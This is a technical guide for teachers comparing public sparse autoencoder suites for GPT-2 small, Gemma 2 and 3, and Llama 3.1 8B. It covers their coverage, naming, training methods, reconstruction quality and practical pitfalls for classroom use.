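Gao and colleagues released what they call a full suite for GPT-2 small with the paper that introduced TopK SAEs for language models. It covers four sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each block. The SAEs come in two widths, with expansion factors of about 43 and 171. Neuronpedia lists 32,768 latents for *2-MLP_32K-OAI* (layer 2 MLP output) and 131,072 each for *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* (layer 0 residual stream) and *0-ATT_128K-OAI* (layer 0 attention output).

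OpenAI's layer numbers differ from Bloom's. OpenAI's residual-stream dictionaries take the vector at the end of a layer or halfway through it, and his take it at the start, so his layer 6 corresponds to the end of OpenAI's layer 5. OpenAI also trained on shorter passages, of 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct, which they attribute to more features being present there.

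They worked mostly on layer 8, because early results on the last layer looked worse. In their comparison across layers, with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, the latents of early layers were the easiest to explain with token patterns. Later layers did better at representing a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation, with a single latent. The reconstruction error rose through the network and then dropped in the last two layers, but the damage to the model's predictions stayed severe there, so the low error in layer 11 is not a good reason to choose that layer.

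At layer 8, Gao and colleagues also measured the effective share of the model's output values that change over 16 token positions when they remove one latent. The share was 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for a single entry of the residual stream. This is some support for using latents as units of intervention, since each one has a fairly specific effect.

They also compared TopK dictionaries with their own ReLU dictionaries, using an automatic method that describes each latent by short token patterns with wildcards. At equal width and similar L0, the descriptions of TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as large a share of the latent's activations as those of ReLU latents, and their precision was more than 0.9 times as high. This fits the earlier point that ReLU leaves weak activations that no simple description covers. But the method can express only very simple patterns. When they ran the model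 on activations simulated from such descriptions, the best case beat a model that predicts each token from the one before it, but most of what the SAE reconstructed remained unexplained.

Gao and colleagues found that most latents in these dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. One latent responds when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern. Another is active inside quotation marks, most strongly inside two nested pairs, and promotes the tokens that close them. They also found a profanity latent in a dictionary with 131,072 latents. Holding it at a negative value made the model swear much less, except when copying from the prompt.

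Gao and colleagues also looked at the most active latents in several layer 8 dictionaries and kept finding the same ones:

- One is active on about 40% of tokens and gets stronger later in the passage.
- One is active on about 35% and gets stronger towards the beginning, leaving out the very first token.
- One marks the first token with a value of about 14.7. It is active on about 30% of tokens, and its smaller values elsewhere look meaningless.
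- One is active on about 20% and peaks on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation, but its ordinary activations look unrelated.

Students looking for concepts can skip all four.

OpenAI also has an older set, from December 2023, for the hidden neurons inside the MLP blocks. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) has dashboards for this set but no live inference, so students can browse the examples but cannot run their own sentences.

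### Sets for attention, circuits and feature splitting

Connor Kissane and others trained dictionaries on the attention output of every layer. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, they report interpretable latents in all of them, often with more than 80% of the loss recovered. That score is probably more informative than the same score for a residual-stream dictionary, because zeroing an attention output removes only what one block contributes. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* also describes the residual-stream score as inflated.

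In May 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released a set of dictionaries it had trained *end to end*. An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce the activation. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, an end-to-end SAE learns to keep the model's output distribution the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The training therefore concentrates on the directions that later layers use. The set is attractive for teaching because a class can compare it with an ordinary dictionary on the same model.

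A set of dictionaries that Bloom published in July 2024 can be used to show feature splitting. They all decompose the residual stream at layer 8 and differ in width. Bloom's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts this set and a copy of Apollo's.

Jacob Dunefsky and others trained transcoders for the MLP blocks, for use in circuit tracing. The Hugging Face collection *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* covers the MLP output of all 12 layers and the residual stream at the start of each. Each of its dictionaries was trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, over three times as many as each of Bloom's twelve dictionaries.

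In late 2026, Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* still lists six of these releases:

| Release | Date | Site | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first set | December 2023 | MLP neurons | `gpt2sm-oai-2023` |
| Bloom | February 2024 | Residual stream, start of each layer | `gpt2sm-res-jb` |
| Kissane and others | March 2024 | Attention output | `gpt2sm-kk` |
| Apollo Research | May 2024 | Residual stream | `gpt2sm-apollojt` |
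| OpenAI, TopK | June 2024 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | `gpt2sm-oai-2024` |
| Bloom, graded widths | July 2024 | Residual stream, layer 8 | `gpt2sm-rfs-jb` |

The list does not include the Dunefsky transcoders or the billion-token collection, so a class that uses either has to download the weights and make its own dashboards. For the listed sets, each dictionary's page generally gives its width, site, activation function and training context, which are worth checking before choosing a layer.

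### What GPT-2 small cannot do

Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, and described it as "not an incredibly performant model". It is a base model, trained only to continue web text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam page. It does not follow instructions or hold a conversation, and its text tends to drift or repeat itself after a few sentences. Its loss of 3.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

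This limits what a GPT-2 small dictionary can contain. The model was not trained to refuse requests or play an assistant, so a search for latents that control such behaviour would at best find latents for text *about* refusals and assistants. Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex latents in GPT-4, including some that respond to the same concept in several languages and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The GPT-2 small latents they highlight concern repetition, quotation marks and the copying of capitalised phrases.

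The effects of steering are also harder to judge. When the unsteered model already drifts off topic, a change of topic after steering is weak evidence that the latent caused it, so students need to compare the steered text with many unsteered continuations of the same prompt.

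## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

A class that needs a more capable model than GPT-2 small can use Gemma, Google's family of open models. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a suite of dictionaries for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024. Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025. The smallest model covered by Gemma Scope has about 2.6 billion parameters, roughly twenty times as many as GPT-2 small. The smallest covered by Gemma Scope 2 has 270 million, about twice as many as GPT-2 small.

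### Coverage of the 2024 suite

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries almost entirely on base models, and every dictionary uses JumpReLU. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B cover three sites in every layer. The 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model each have residual-stream dictionaries at three layers.

| Model | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | Training tokens |
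|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | 16K | All layers | All layers | All layers | 4 billion |
| | 32K | – | – | 12 | 8 billion |
| | 65K | All layers | All layers | All layers | 8 billion |
| | 131K, 262K, 524K | – | – | 12 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | – | – | 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion |
| 9B (42 layers) | 16K | All layers | All layers | All layers | 4 billion |
| | 32K, 65K | – | – | 20 | 8 billion |
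| | 131K | All layers | All layers | All layers | 8 billion |
| | 262K, 524K | – | – | 20 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | – | – | 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |
| 27B (46 layers) | 131K | – | – | 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16K | – | – | 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion |
| | 131K | – | – | 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion |

Layer numbers start at 0, and each residual-stream dictionary takes as input the vector at the end of its layer. One attention block has already run by the end of layer 0, so the latents there can respond to context, unlike Bloom's layer 0 latents for GPT-2 small.

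The attention dictionaries take the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. Their directions are in a different space from the residual stream, so a student can't steer by adding one of them to a residual-stream vector.

Layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model have a dictionary at every doubling of width from 16K to 524K, with matching sparsity coefficients. This series is for studying feature splitting. The 1M dictionaries at the same layers are not part of it, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them with a different range of coefficients. The 16K dictionaries were trained on only half as many tokens as the others in the series, so training length may account for a small part of any difference between them and the wider ones.

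### Why 400 dictionaries make 2,000 files

The table covers 431 dictionaries, counting one for each combination of model, site, layer and width. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 400, with over 30 million latents in total. But they released each combination at several levels of sparsity, about five on average, so the total number of trained SAEs is over 2,000.

Each folder name includes the dictionary's average L0. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the 2B model's residual stream, has six folders for layer 2 at width 16K: `average_l0_13`, `24`, `53`, `141`, `142` and `304`. The dictionary with an L0 of 304 has over twenty times as many active latents per token, on average, as the one with an L0 of 13. "Gemma Scope, layer 2, 16K" is therefore not enough to identify a dictionary, and a worksheet should give the whole path. For example, the path for the dictionary in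 Neuronpedia's original demo is `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71`, according to the suite's landing page.

It's also better to download single folders than whole repositories. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att*, which holds only the attention dictionaries for the 2B model, takes up 175 GB.

The L0 in a folder name is an average over the developers' evaluation text, and L0 differs on other text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists an L0 of 38.3 for a layer 6 dictionary labelled 36, and 118.4 for one labelled 107. A student whose measurement is 10% off the label probably hasn't made a mistake.

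### Training effort

The smallest token count in the table, 4 billion, is 13 times what Bloom used for each of his GPT-2 small dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues report that a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of width 131K on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. This produces a dictionary for only one layer, site and sparsity level, which helps explain why the whole suite needed over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

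Storage was just as large a problem. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site and layer of the 9B model fill about 100 TiB, and the project stored about 20 PiB in total. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because they wanted to train many dictionaries on them. They estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them.

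Lieberum and colleagues trained the dictionaries on passages of 1,024 tokens, so prompts don't need to stay under 128 tokens as they do with Bloom's dictionaries. They left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The start token normally opens every Gemma prompt, but dictionaries that weren't trained on it can't be expected to reconstruct it well, so students should drop it before they average anything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* excludes the same tokens when it evaluates the suite.

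### Reconstruction quality

At a given L0, delta loss is higher for residual-stream dictionaries than for attention or MLP dictionaries, while the fraction of variance unexplained is about the same at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues explain that everything earlier layers pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, so even a small error there can hurt the model's predictions. A single attention or MLP block adds only a small part of that stream, so a fairly large error in its output does little damage. A low delta loss at an MLP site is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is good.

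Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the model's loss as 2.94 without the layer 12 dictionary and 3.05 with it, a delta loss of 0.11. Bloom's dictionaries have a delta loss of about 0.15 in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, but the comparison is rough because the texts and tokenizers differ.

The same page can confuse students in two places. It lists the architecture as `jumprelu` but the activation function as `relu`; the architecture entry is the correct one. It also lists the Pile, a public text collection, as the dataset. This is presumably the text used to make the dashboards, since Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data.

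Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same sparsity, which seems to be a reason to choose the widest one a class can load. However, the extra latents may represent frequent combinations of features that a narrower dictionary already has, and Lieberum and colleagues consider it unclear whether this helps or hurts in practice. They also found that most latents fire less often as width grows, although a small cluster still fires very often. Students with a wide dictionary will therefore need more text to find examples of most latents firing.

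Sparsity also matters for interventions. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributes to the score of the correct next token, and used these estimates to calculate an effective number of latents. With 50 active latents, this number ranges from 1, if a single latent accounts for the whole effect, to 50, if all contribute equally. As more latents become active, the effect spreads more evenly over them, especially in the residual stream. Removing a single latent is therefore likely to change less in a dictionary with a high L0.

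Reconstruction quality also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested the dictionaries on parts of the Pile and found that reconstruction was best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of formulaic exercises, and worst on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect that Europarl did worst because the training text was mostly English. A class on multilingual latents should expect worse reconstruction than the headline figures.

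Reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then climbs quickly. It is nearly flat after 100 tokens in the attention dictionaries and levels off more slowly in the residual stream. At MLP sites, it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly. A ten-word classroom prompt will therefore tend to have lower error than the average over long passages.

Lower precision, by contrast, made a negligible difference when Lieberum and colleagues ran both the model and the dictionaries in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, instead of 32-bit. The 16-bit weights take half the memory.

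### The 2B transcoders

The 2024 suite also includes transcoders for every MLP block of the 2B model. At the same L0, these transcoders raise the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output do. Jacob Dunefsky and others had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons without settling on one: Gemma's MLP blocks have a different design, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, the training recipes differ in other ways, or one of the two implementations has a bug.

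These transcoders take as input the vector just after the normalization step that precedes the MLP block, with that step's scaling parameters already folded into the MLP's weights. In TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, the settings are `fold_ln=True`, `center_writing_weights=False` and `center_unembed=False`. Without the folding, the inputs have the wrong scale but the right number of entries, so students may get no error message.

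### Base dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model

Most students will want to study a model that answers questions, but the 2024 suite has only a few SAEs for one. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base model could be used instead. They trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model at layers 9, 20 and 31, had that model write 1,024 responses, and measured its loss on them with each kind of SAE inserted. The base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the instruction-tuned model.

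The fraction of variance unexplained looked less favourable, with a clearer gap between the two. Lieberum and colleagues tentatively suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base dictionary would miss these new features and lose some variance, but very little of the model's performance. If they are right, this is awkward for teaching, because students would be looking for the chat-specific features.

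Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in the markers that Gemma uses for a user's question and the model's answer, not on real conversations. The test therefore shows only that base-model SAEs are nearly as good as SAEs trained on web text in chat formatting. SAEs trained on real conversations might have done better than both.

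Inserting a base dictionary sometimes lowered the loss on the users' questions. This doesn't mean that the dictionary improved the model, because instruction tuning trains a model to write good answers, not to predict what a user will ask. Students should therefore compute delta loss on the response alone.

Lieberum and colleagues trained no separate dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 2B model, the most practical of these for a class. They report only that the base model's dictionaries transfer well to it, as measured by variance unexplained on user prompts at layers 4, 12 and 21. Researchers rely on transfer more widely than this. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites this result and applies the 16K base dictionaries to all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model, although the direct comparison covered only three layers.

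### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes a suite for all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). The suite has dictionaries for every layer of both the base and instruction-tuned models at each size. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as in 2024, and trained over a trillion parameters. By then, Google DeepMind had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

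The dictionaries still use JumpReLU, but the training loss is different. In 2024 the developers chose a sparsity coefficient and found out the L0 afterwards, which is why the old folders have names like `average_l0_141`. Now they set a target $L_0^\star$ and penalise the distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

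The penalty is zero at the target L0 and grows as the number of active latents rises above or falls below it. SAEs from different layers can therefore have about the same L0, which makes them easier to compare.

Training also penalizes latents that fire too often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, so a teacher should not have to check for them before class.

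The developers also used Matryoshka training, in which the first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Google DeepMind says this fixed certain flaws in the original suite. McDougall and colleagues found that low-numbered latents in the 1B model's residual stream fire considerably more often than later ones, though the order is not strict.

Gemma Scope 2 supports chat models much better than the original suite. McDougall and colleagues started each instruction-tuned dictionary from the trained base dictionary and continued training on conversations. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the matching Gemma model write the responses. This removes the weakness in the 2024 comparison, where the chat text was really web text. Because each instruction-tuned dictionary began as a copy of the base one, a latent in the base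 dictionary should often have a recognisable counterpart at the same index in the instruction-tuned one. Students could look up both and see what changed, which the older suite doesn't support well, though they should check the match on the dashboards first.

### Skip-transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries

Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer of every model, with and without a *skip connection*. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from the input to the output:

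$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

Part of what an MLP block does is close to linear. A transcoder without the skip matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ has to use some of its latents on this part, while one with the matrix can use them for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the unexplained variance at a given L0. However, students have no latents to examine for whatever passes through $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$.

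The other new types handle features that the network spreads over several layers, which separate dictionaries would represent several times or only in part. A *crosscoder* decomposes the residual stream at four layers together. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and any later ones in the set. A *cross-layer transcoder* does the same for MLP blocks across the whole model, so one latent can represent a contribution made by several blocks. Cross-layer transcoders are very large, and the developers trained them only for the 270M and 1B models. They are mainly useful for attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through the latents that contributed to it.

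### Which folder to use

Each model's repository has two groups of single-layer folders. Folders whose names end in `_all` cover every layer in a few configurations, and the others cover four layers in many configurations. The table takes folder names from the model card, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, and settings from the technical paper.

| Folder | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
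| `resid_post` | Four | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M | 10, 50, 150 |
| `attn_out`, `mlp_out`, `transcoder` | Four | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| `resid_post_all`, `attn_out_all`, `mlp_out_all`, `transcoder_all` | Every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| `crosscoder` | Four, jointly | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| `clt` (270M and 1B only) | Every layer, jointly | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

The four layers lie at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth:

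| Model | Layers with the wider choice |
|---|---|
| 270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| 1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 |
| 4B | 9, 17, 22, 29 |
| 12B | 12, 24, 31, 41 |
| 27B | 16, 31, 40, 53 |

Google recommends the four-layer folders for anything except full circuit analysis, with a width of 64K or 256K and a "medium" L0, which means 30 to 60. A "small" L0 is 10 to 20 and a "large" one is 60 to 150. The `config.json` file next to each dictionary gives its exact L0. For full circuit analysis, Google suggests the all-layer transcoders with skip connections, and a width of 16K if computing power is limited.

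The recommended dictionaries exist at only four layers of each model, because the all-layer folders have no medium L0 setting and no 64K width. A class that wants to follow a concept through the whole network has to choose between an L0 of about 10 and one of about 100. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which analyses every layer of the 1B, 12B and 27B models, uses a width of 16K and an L0 of 10 to 20. The lower L0 also seems better for beginners reading dashboards, because they have fewer latents to look at on each token.

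The card's sample code also needs a correction. It tries to load `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small` from the 4B model's `resid_post` folder, but that folder covers only four layers, and layer 12 is not one of them. The folder does have layer 17, and `resid_post_all` should have layer 12. The card also describes a `clt` folder, although it lists cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. Google seems to have used the same template for several repositories, so the file listing is a better guide to what a repository contains.

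For one combination of width and L0 in each four-layer group, the developers trained extra copies that differ only in the random seed. A class can use these to make the comparison Bloom had hoped for with GPT-2 small, without training anything.

### What the 270M and 1B dictionaries change

Until the end of 2025, a teacher with modest hardware had to choose between GPT-2 small, a well-documented 2019 model that can't hold a conversation, and the much larger Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries for the 270M and 1B Gemma 3 models largely remove the need to choose. They cover every layer of a recent model at three sites, and the instruction-tuned versions can answer students' questions and may decline some. These two sizes also have the fullest coverage, since only they come with cross-layer transcoders. As with the larger models, the dictionaries have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, but users have to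 accept Google's terms for the model itself, according to the *Gemma 3 model card*.

Little evidence on quality has been published at these sizes. For the 1B model, McDougall and colleagues plot the results but don't give the values. Reconstruction of the residual stream improves with width and with L0, and neither affects the latents' interpretability much. Latents that fire more often score slightly worse on interpretability. For the 270M model, they report no separate reconstruction or interpretability scores, so a teacher who picks it will have to measure delta loss first.

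Their interpretability test is also fairly lenient. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and texts on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation of when it fires. The model then uses the explanation to sort a shuffled list of texts into the two groups. It doesn't have to predict *how strongly* the latent fires, which probably makes it even easier for a broad explanation to score well.

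Teaching material for the smaller models is also limited. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page has dashboards for the base model, but in spring 2026 students could not run their own sentences through the model there. The Gemma Scope 2 demo, Neuronpedia's *Examining Safety-Relevant Features and Circuits in Gemma 3*, uses the instruction-tuned 27B model and directs beginners to the original Gemma Scope demo, which is easier.

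For Gemma 3 1B, *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers an independent alternative. Participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained these SAEs with leftover computing time. The SAEs cover every residual-stream layer of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the release gives statistics for each one, which the Gemma Scope 2 paper does not. The participants say they didn't tune the settings aggressively. They also chose narrow inner levels to make the most frequent features easier to study, at some risk of feature hedging.

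With the Gemma 2 2B versions, a class can compare dictionaries trained using the Matryoshka method with the 2024 dictionaries, which were trained on the same model without it. The 2024 dictionaries of increasing size at layer 12 are probably still the clearest material for showing feature splitting, because their training does not discourage a general latent from splitting into more specific ones.

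## Llama Scope and other dictionaries for Llama and Qwen models

Llama Scope covers only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas each Gemma suite covers several models. He et al., a group centred on Fudan University that publishes as OpenMOSS, released it in October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope. They treated every layer alike, so a class can compare any two layers without first checking which autoencoders are available.

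### 256 dictionaries and how to read their names

Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, has four kinds of dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers: sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at the end of the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP block. Each kind comes in two widths, 8 and 32 times the model's 4,096 dimensions, which gives 32,768 and 131,072 latents. In total there are 256 dictionaries with about 21 million latents. A quarter of the dictionaries are transcoders, so students can trace circuits through every MLP block of an 8B model.

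In the name `L15R-8x-TopK`, `L15` is layer 15, counting from 0, and `R` is the residual stream. The other positions are `A` (attention output), `M` (MLP output) and `TC` (transcoder). `8x` is the expansion factor, the smaller of the two available. `TopK` is the activation function used in training, and `Vanilla` in its place marks a ReLU dictionary that He and colleagues trained for comparison. An `X` instead of the layer number, as in `LXR-8x`, stands for all 32 layers. Unlike Gemma Scope, Llama Scope has only one sparsity level for each combination of layer, position and width, so `L15R-8x` is enough to identify a dictionary on a worksheet.

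Neuronpedia uses its own names for the dictionaries. For example, it calls L4R-8x *4-llamascope-res-32k* and lists the source of the weights as `Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x`. The Hugging Face page that He and colleagues call Llama-Scope contains only a readme. That page has moved from the account named in the paper, `fnlp`, to `OpenMOSS-Team`, so older tutorials may show the old address.

### How the training differs from ordinary TopK

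For TopK's ranking of the pre-activations to make sense, the decoder columns should all have the same length, and trainers usually reset them to length 1 after every step. He and colleagues let the lengths vary and put them into the ranking instead:

$$s_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's encoder row, $b_i$ its bias and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder column. Suppose there is room for one more latent. Latent A has a pre-activation of 2.0 and a column of length 0.5, and latent B has 1.2 and 1.5. The plain ranking would keep A. The new one keeps B, with a score of 1.8 against 1.0, because B adds the longer vector to the reconstruction. He and colleagues conjecture that the usual method, which also strips out part of each gradient, makes training less efficient by adding noise to the optimizer.

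After training, Llama Scope divides each decoder column by its length and multiplies the matching encoder row and bias by that length. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and gives every column a length of 1. A latent with a value of 3 therefore adds a vector of length 3, which gives students a natural scale for choosing a steering strength.

The second change is to start training with 4,096 active latents per token and gradually reduce that number to the final $k$ over the first 10% of steps. When He and colleagues used the final $k$ throughout, some latents didn't activate until training was half over. They used no additional loss to revive dead latents, and report that dead latents were rarely an issue.

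The attention dictionaries may have many dead latents. *Llamascopium*, the page for OpenMOSS's training library, has an August 2025 news entry on the group's work tracing dead latents mainly to attention outputs, which vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. The group also proposed a new initialization as a remedy. Llama Scope predates this work, so its `A` dictionaries are worth checking for dead latents before a class uses them.

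### A TopK dictionary that isn't TopK any more

The last change comes after training. He and colleagues drop the ranking and give the dictionary a threshold $\theta$, chosen so that $k$ latents exceed it on an average token of the training text:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big[\#\{i : z_i > \theta\}\big] = k.$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation after the rescaling above, and $H$ is the step function. The result is a JumpReLU dictionary in which all latents share one threshold, whereas in Gemma Scope each latent has its own learned threshold.

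A student who loads a "TopK" dictionary with $k = 50$ from this suite will see about 50 active latents per token on average, but rarely exactly 50. One token may have 30 and the next 80. An assignment that asks students to confirm that exactly 50 latents are active on every token will make correct code look broken. The benefit is that a latent's activity no longer depends on the other latents, which He and colleagues give as a reason for the conversion.

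The architecture labels are confusing. The paper and the full dictionary names use the label TopK, while Neuronpedia lists the same dictionary's architecture as `jumprelu` and includes the same misleading `relu` entry as on its Gemma pages.

Because the threshold is fixed, the scale of the input also matters. He and colleagues trained on activations scaled to an average length of 64, the square root of 4,096. They write that they then rescaled the weights so that the dictionary accepts raw activations. If a student's code applies the scaling twice, or omits it when the weights still expect it, many latents end up on the wrong side of $\theta$. An average L0 of 5 or 500 on ordinary English text probably indicates this mistake. As with Gemma Scope, students should leave out the start token.

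### Reconstruction and interpretability

He et al. tested the converted dictionaries on 50 million tokens of held-out text. They also compared the dictionaries for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23 with ReLU dictionaries trained with otherwise identical settings. The converted dictionaries had an L0 of around 50, compared with around 150 for the ReLU ones, and their explained variance and delta loss were as good or better. At a given L0, wider dictionaries reconstructed better than narrower ones.

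The absolute figures are less impressive. In the plots for these three layers, explained variance lies between about 64% and 76%, while Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries reach 92% or more in the middle layers. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but a difference in formulas doesn't explain the gap. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score above zero by that measure, so the usual formula would give Llama Scope lower scores.

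The delta loss of the best plotted dictionaries grows with depth, from roughly 0.1 at layer 7 to 0.16 at layer 15 and 0.3 at layer 23. Layer 15 or earlier is a safer choice for exercises in which students replace activations with reconstructions.

He and colleagues also report that residual-stream dictionaries generally do better than those at the other positions on all their measures, including delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma, where the residual stream had the highest delta loss. He and colleagues suggest that a single block may contribute only a small part of some features, making its output noisier and harder to decompose. That could explain poor reconstruction at the other positions, but not why the Gemma results differ.

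To assess interpretability, He and colleagues picked 128 latents at random from each of six dictionaries of the narrower width, three TopK and three ReLU. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly, described the pattern and rated its clarity from 1 to 5. The ratings showed no significant difference between TopK and ReLU. He and colleagues then read a subset by hand and found about 10% of the latents uninterpretable. They did not try to separate the higher grades because they were too hard to tell apart.

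Ten percent is probably optimistic for students' purposes, because the test used only the strongest activations. That also means the test couldn't show any benefit from TopK removing weak activations.

How often the latents fire is less certain, because He and colleagues state targets rather than results. They aimed for about 10% of latents not to fire in 100,000 tokens, and for fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Latents in the first group aren't necessarily dead in the sense used earlier, since a latent for a rare subject can easily go 100,000 tokens without firing. The second target would allow up to 655 very frequent latents in a dictionary of width 32,768.

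### Wider dictionaries and new latents

Zhengfu He and colleagues also examined whether a wider dictionary contains new features or only frequent combinations of old ones. They started from a layer 15 latent for historical events that harmed humanity and collected 36 latents with similar decoder directions from three dictionaries. Even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28. When they drew as many random directions as a dictionary has latents, the most similar pair reached only about 0.1.

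The wide dictionary had a latent that responded only to Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower dictionaries was a latent for historical movements in general. The researchers conclude that wider dictionaries can learn entirely new features. Their evidence is a single cluster they chose themselves, and the Brexit latent could equally be a case of feature splitting. Llama Scope has only two widths, so it can't show the intermediate steps that Gemma Scope's graded series of widths can.

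### Long texts and the instruction-tuned model

Llama Scope works far better on long prompts than Bloom's dictionaries do. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, then tested two layer 15 dictionaries on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The original TopK rule would have kept L0 at 50 for any text. Because the converted dictionaries use a threshold instead, students can use L0 as well as reconstruction error to notice unfamiliar input.

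Llama Scope also tests its 64 residual-stream dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, inserting them one at a time as the model runs on about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Neither delta loss nor L0 rose significantly, except with the two dictionaries at layer 31.

With L15R-32x, the loss increased by 0.162 on the base model and by only 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one, at the same L0. Both the model and the text changed between the two measurements, so the difference can't be attributed to either one. He et al. caution against concluding that the dictionary suits the instruction-tuned model better, and suggest that the chat tasks are more robust to the errors an SAE introduces.

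The test also doesn't show whether the base dictionaries miss features that appear only in the chat model. Lieberum and colleagues could look for such features in Gemma because they had dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned model. Llama Scope has no such dictionaries, so its result shows only that the reconstruction does little damage.

Layer 31 is the last layer, just before the final normalization and the output. Both of its residual-stream dictionaries failed on the instruction-tuned model, and He and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A class that works with the instruction-tuned model can use layer 30 instead.

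### Llama Scope R1 and Llama Scope 2

The same group has since released two successors, neither of which replaces the original. *Llama Scope R1*, on Neuronpedia, has residual-stream dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to write out its reasoning before it answers. These dictionaries suit a class on reasoning models.

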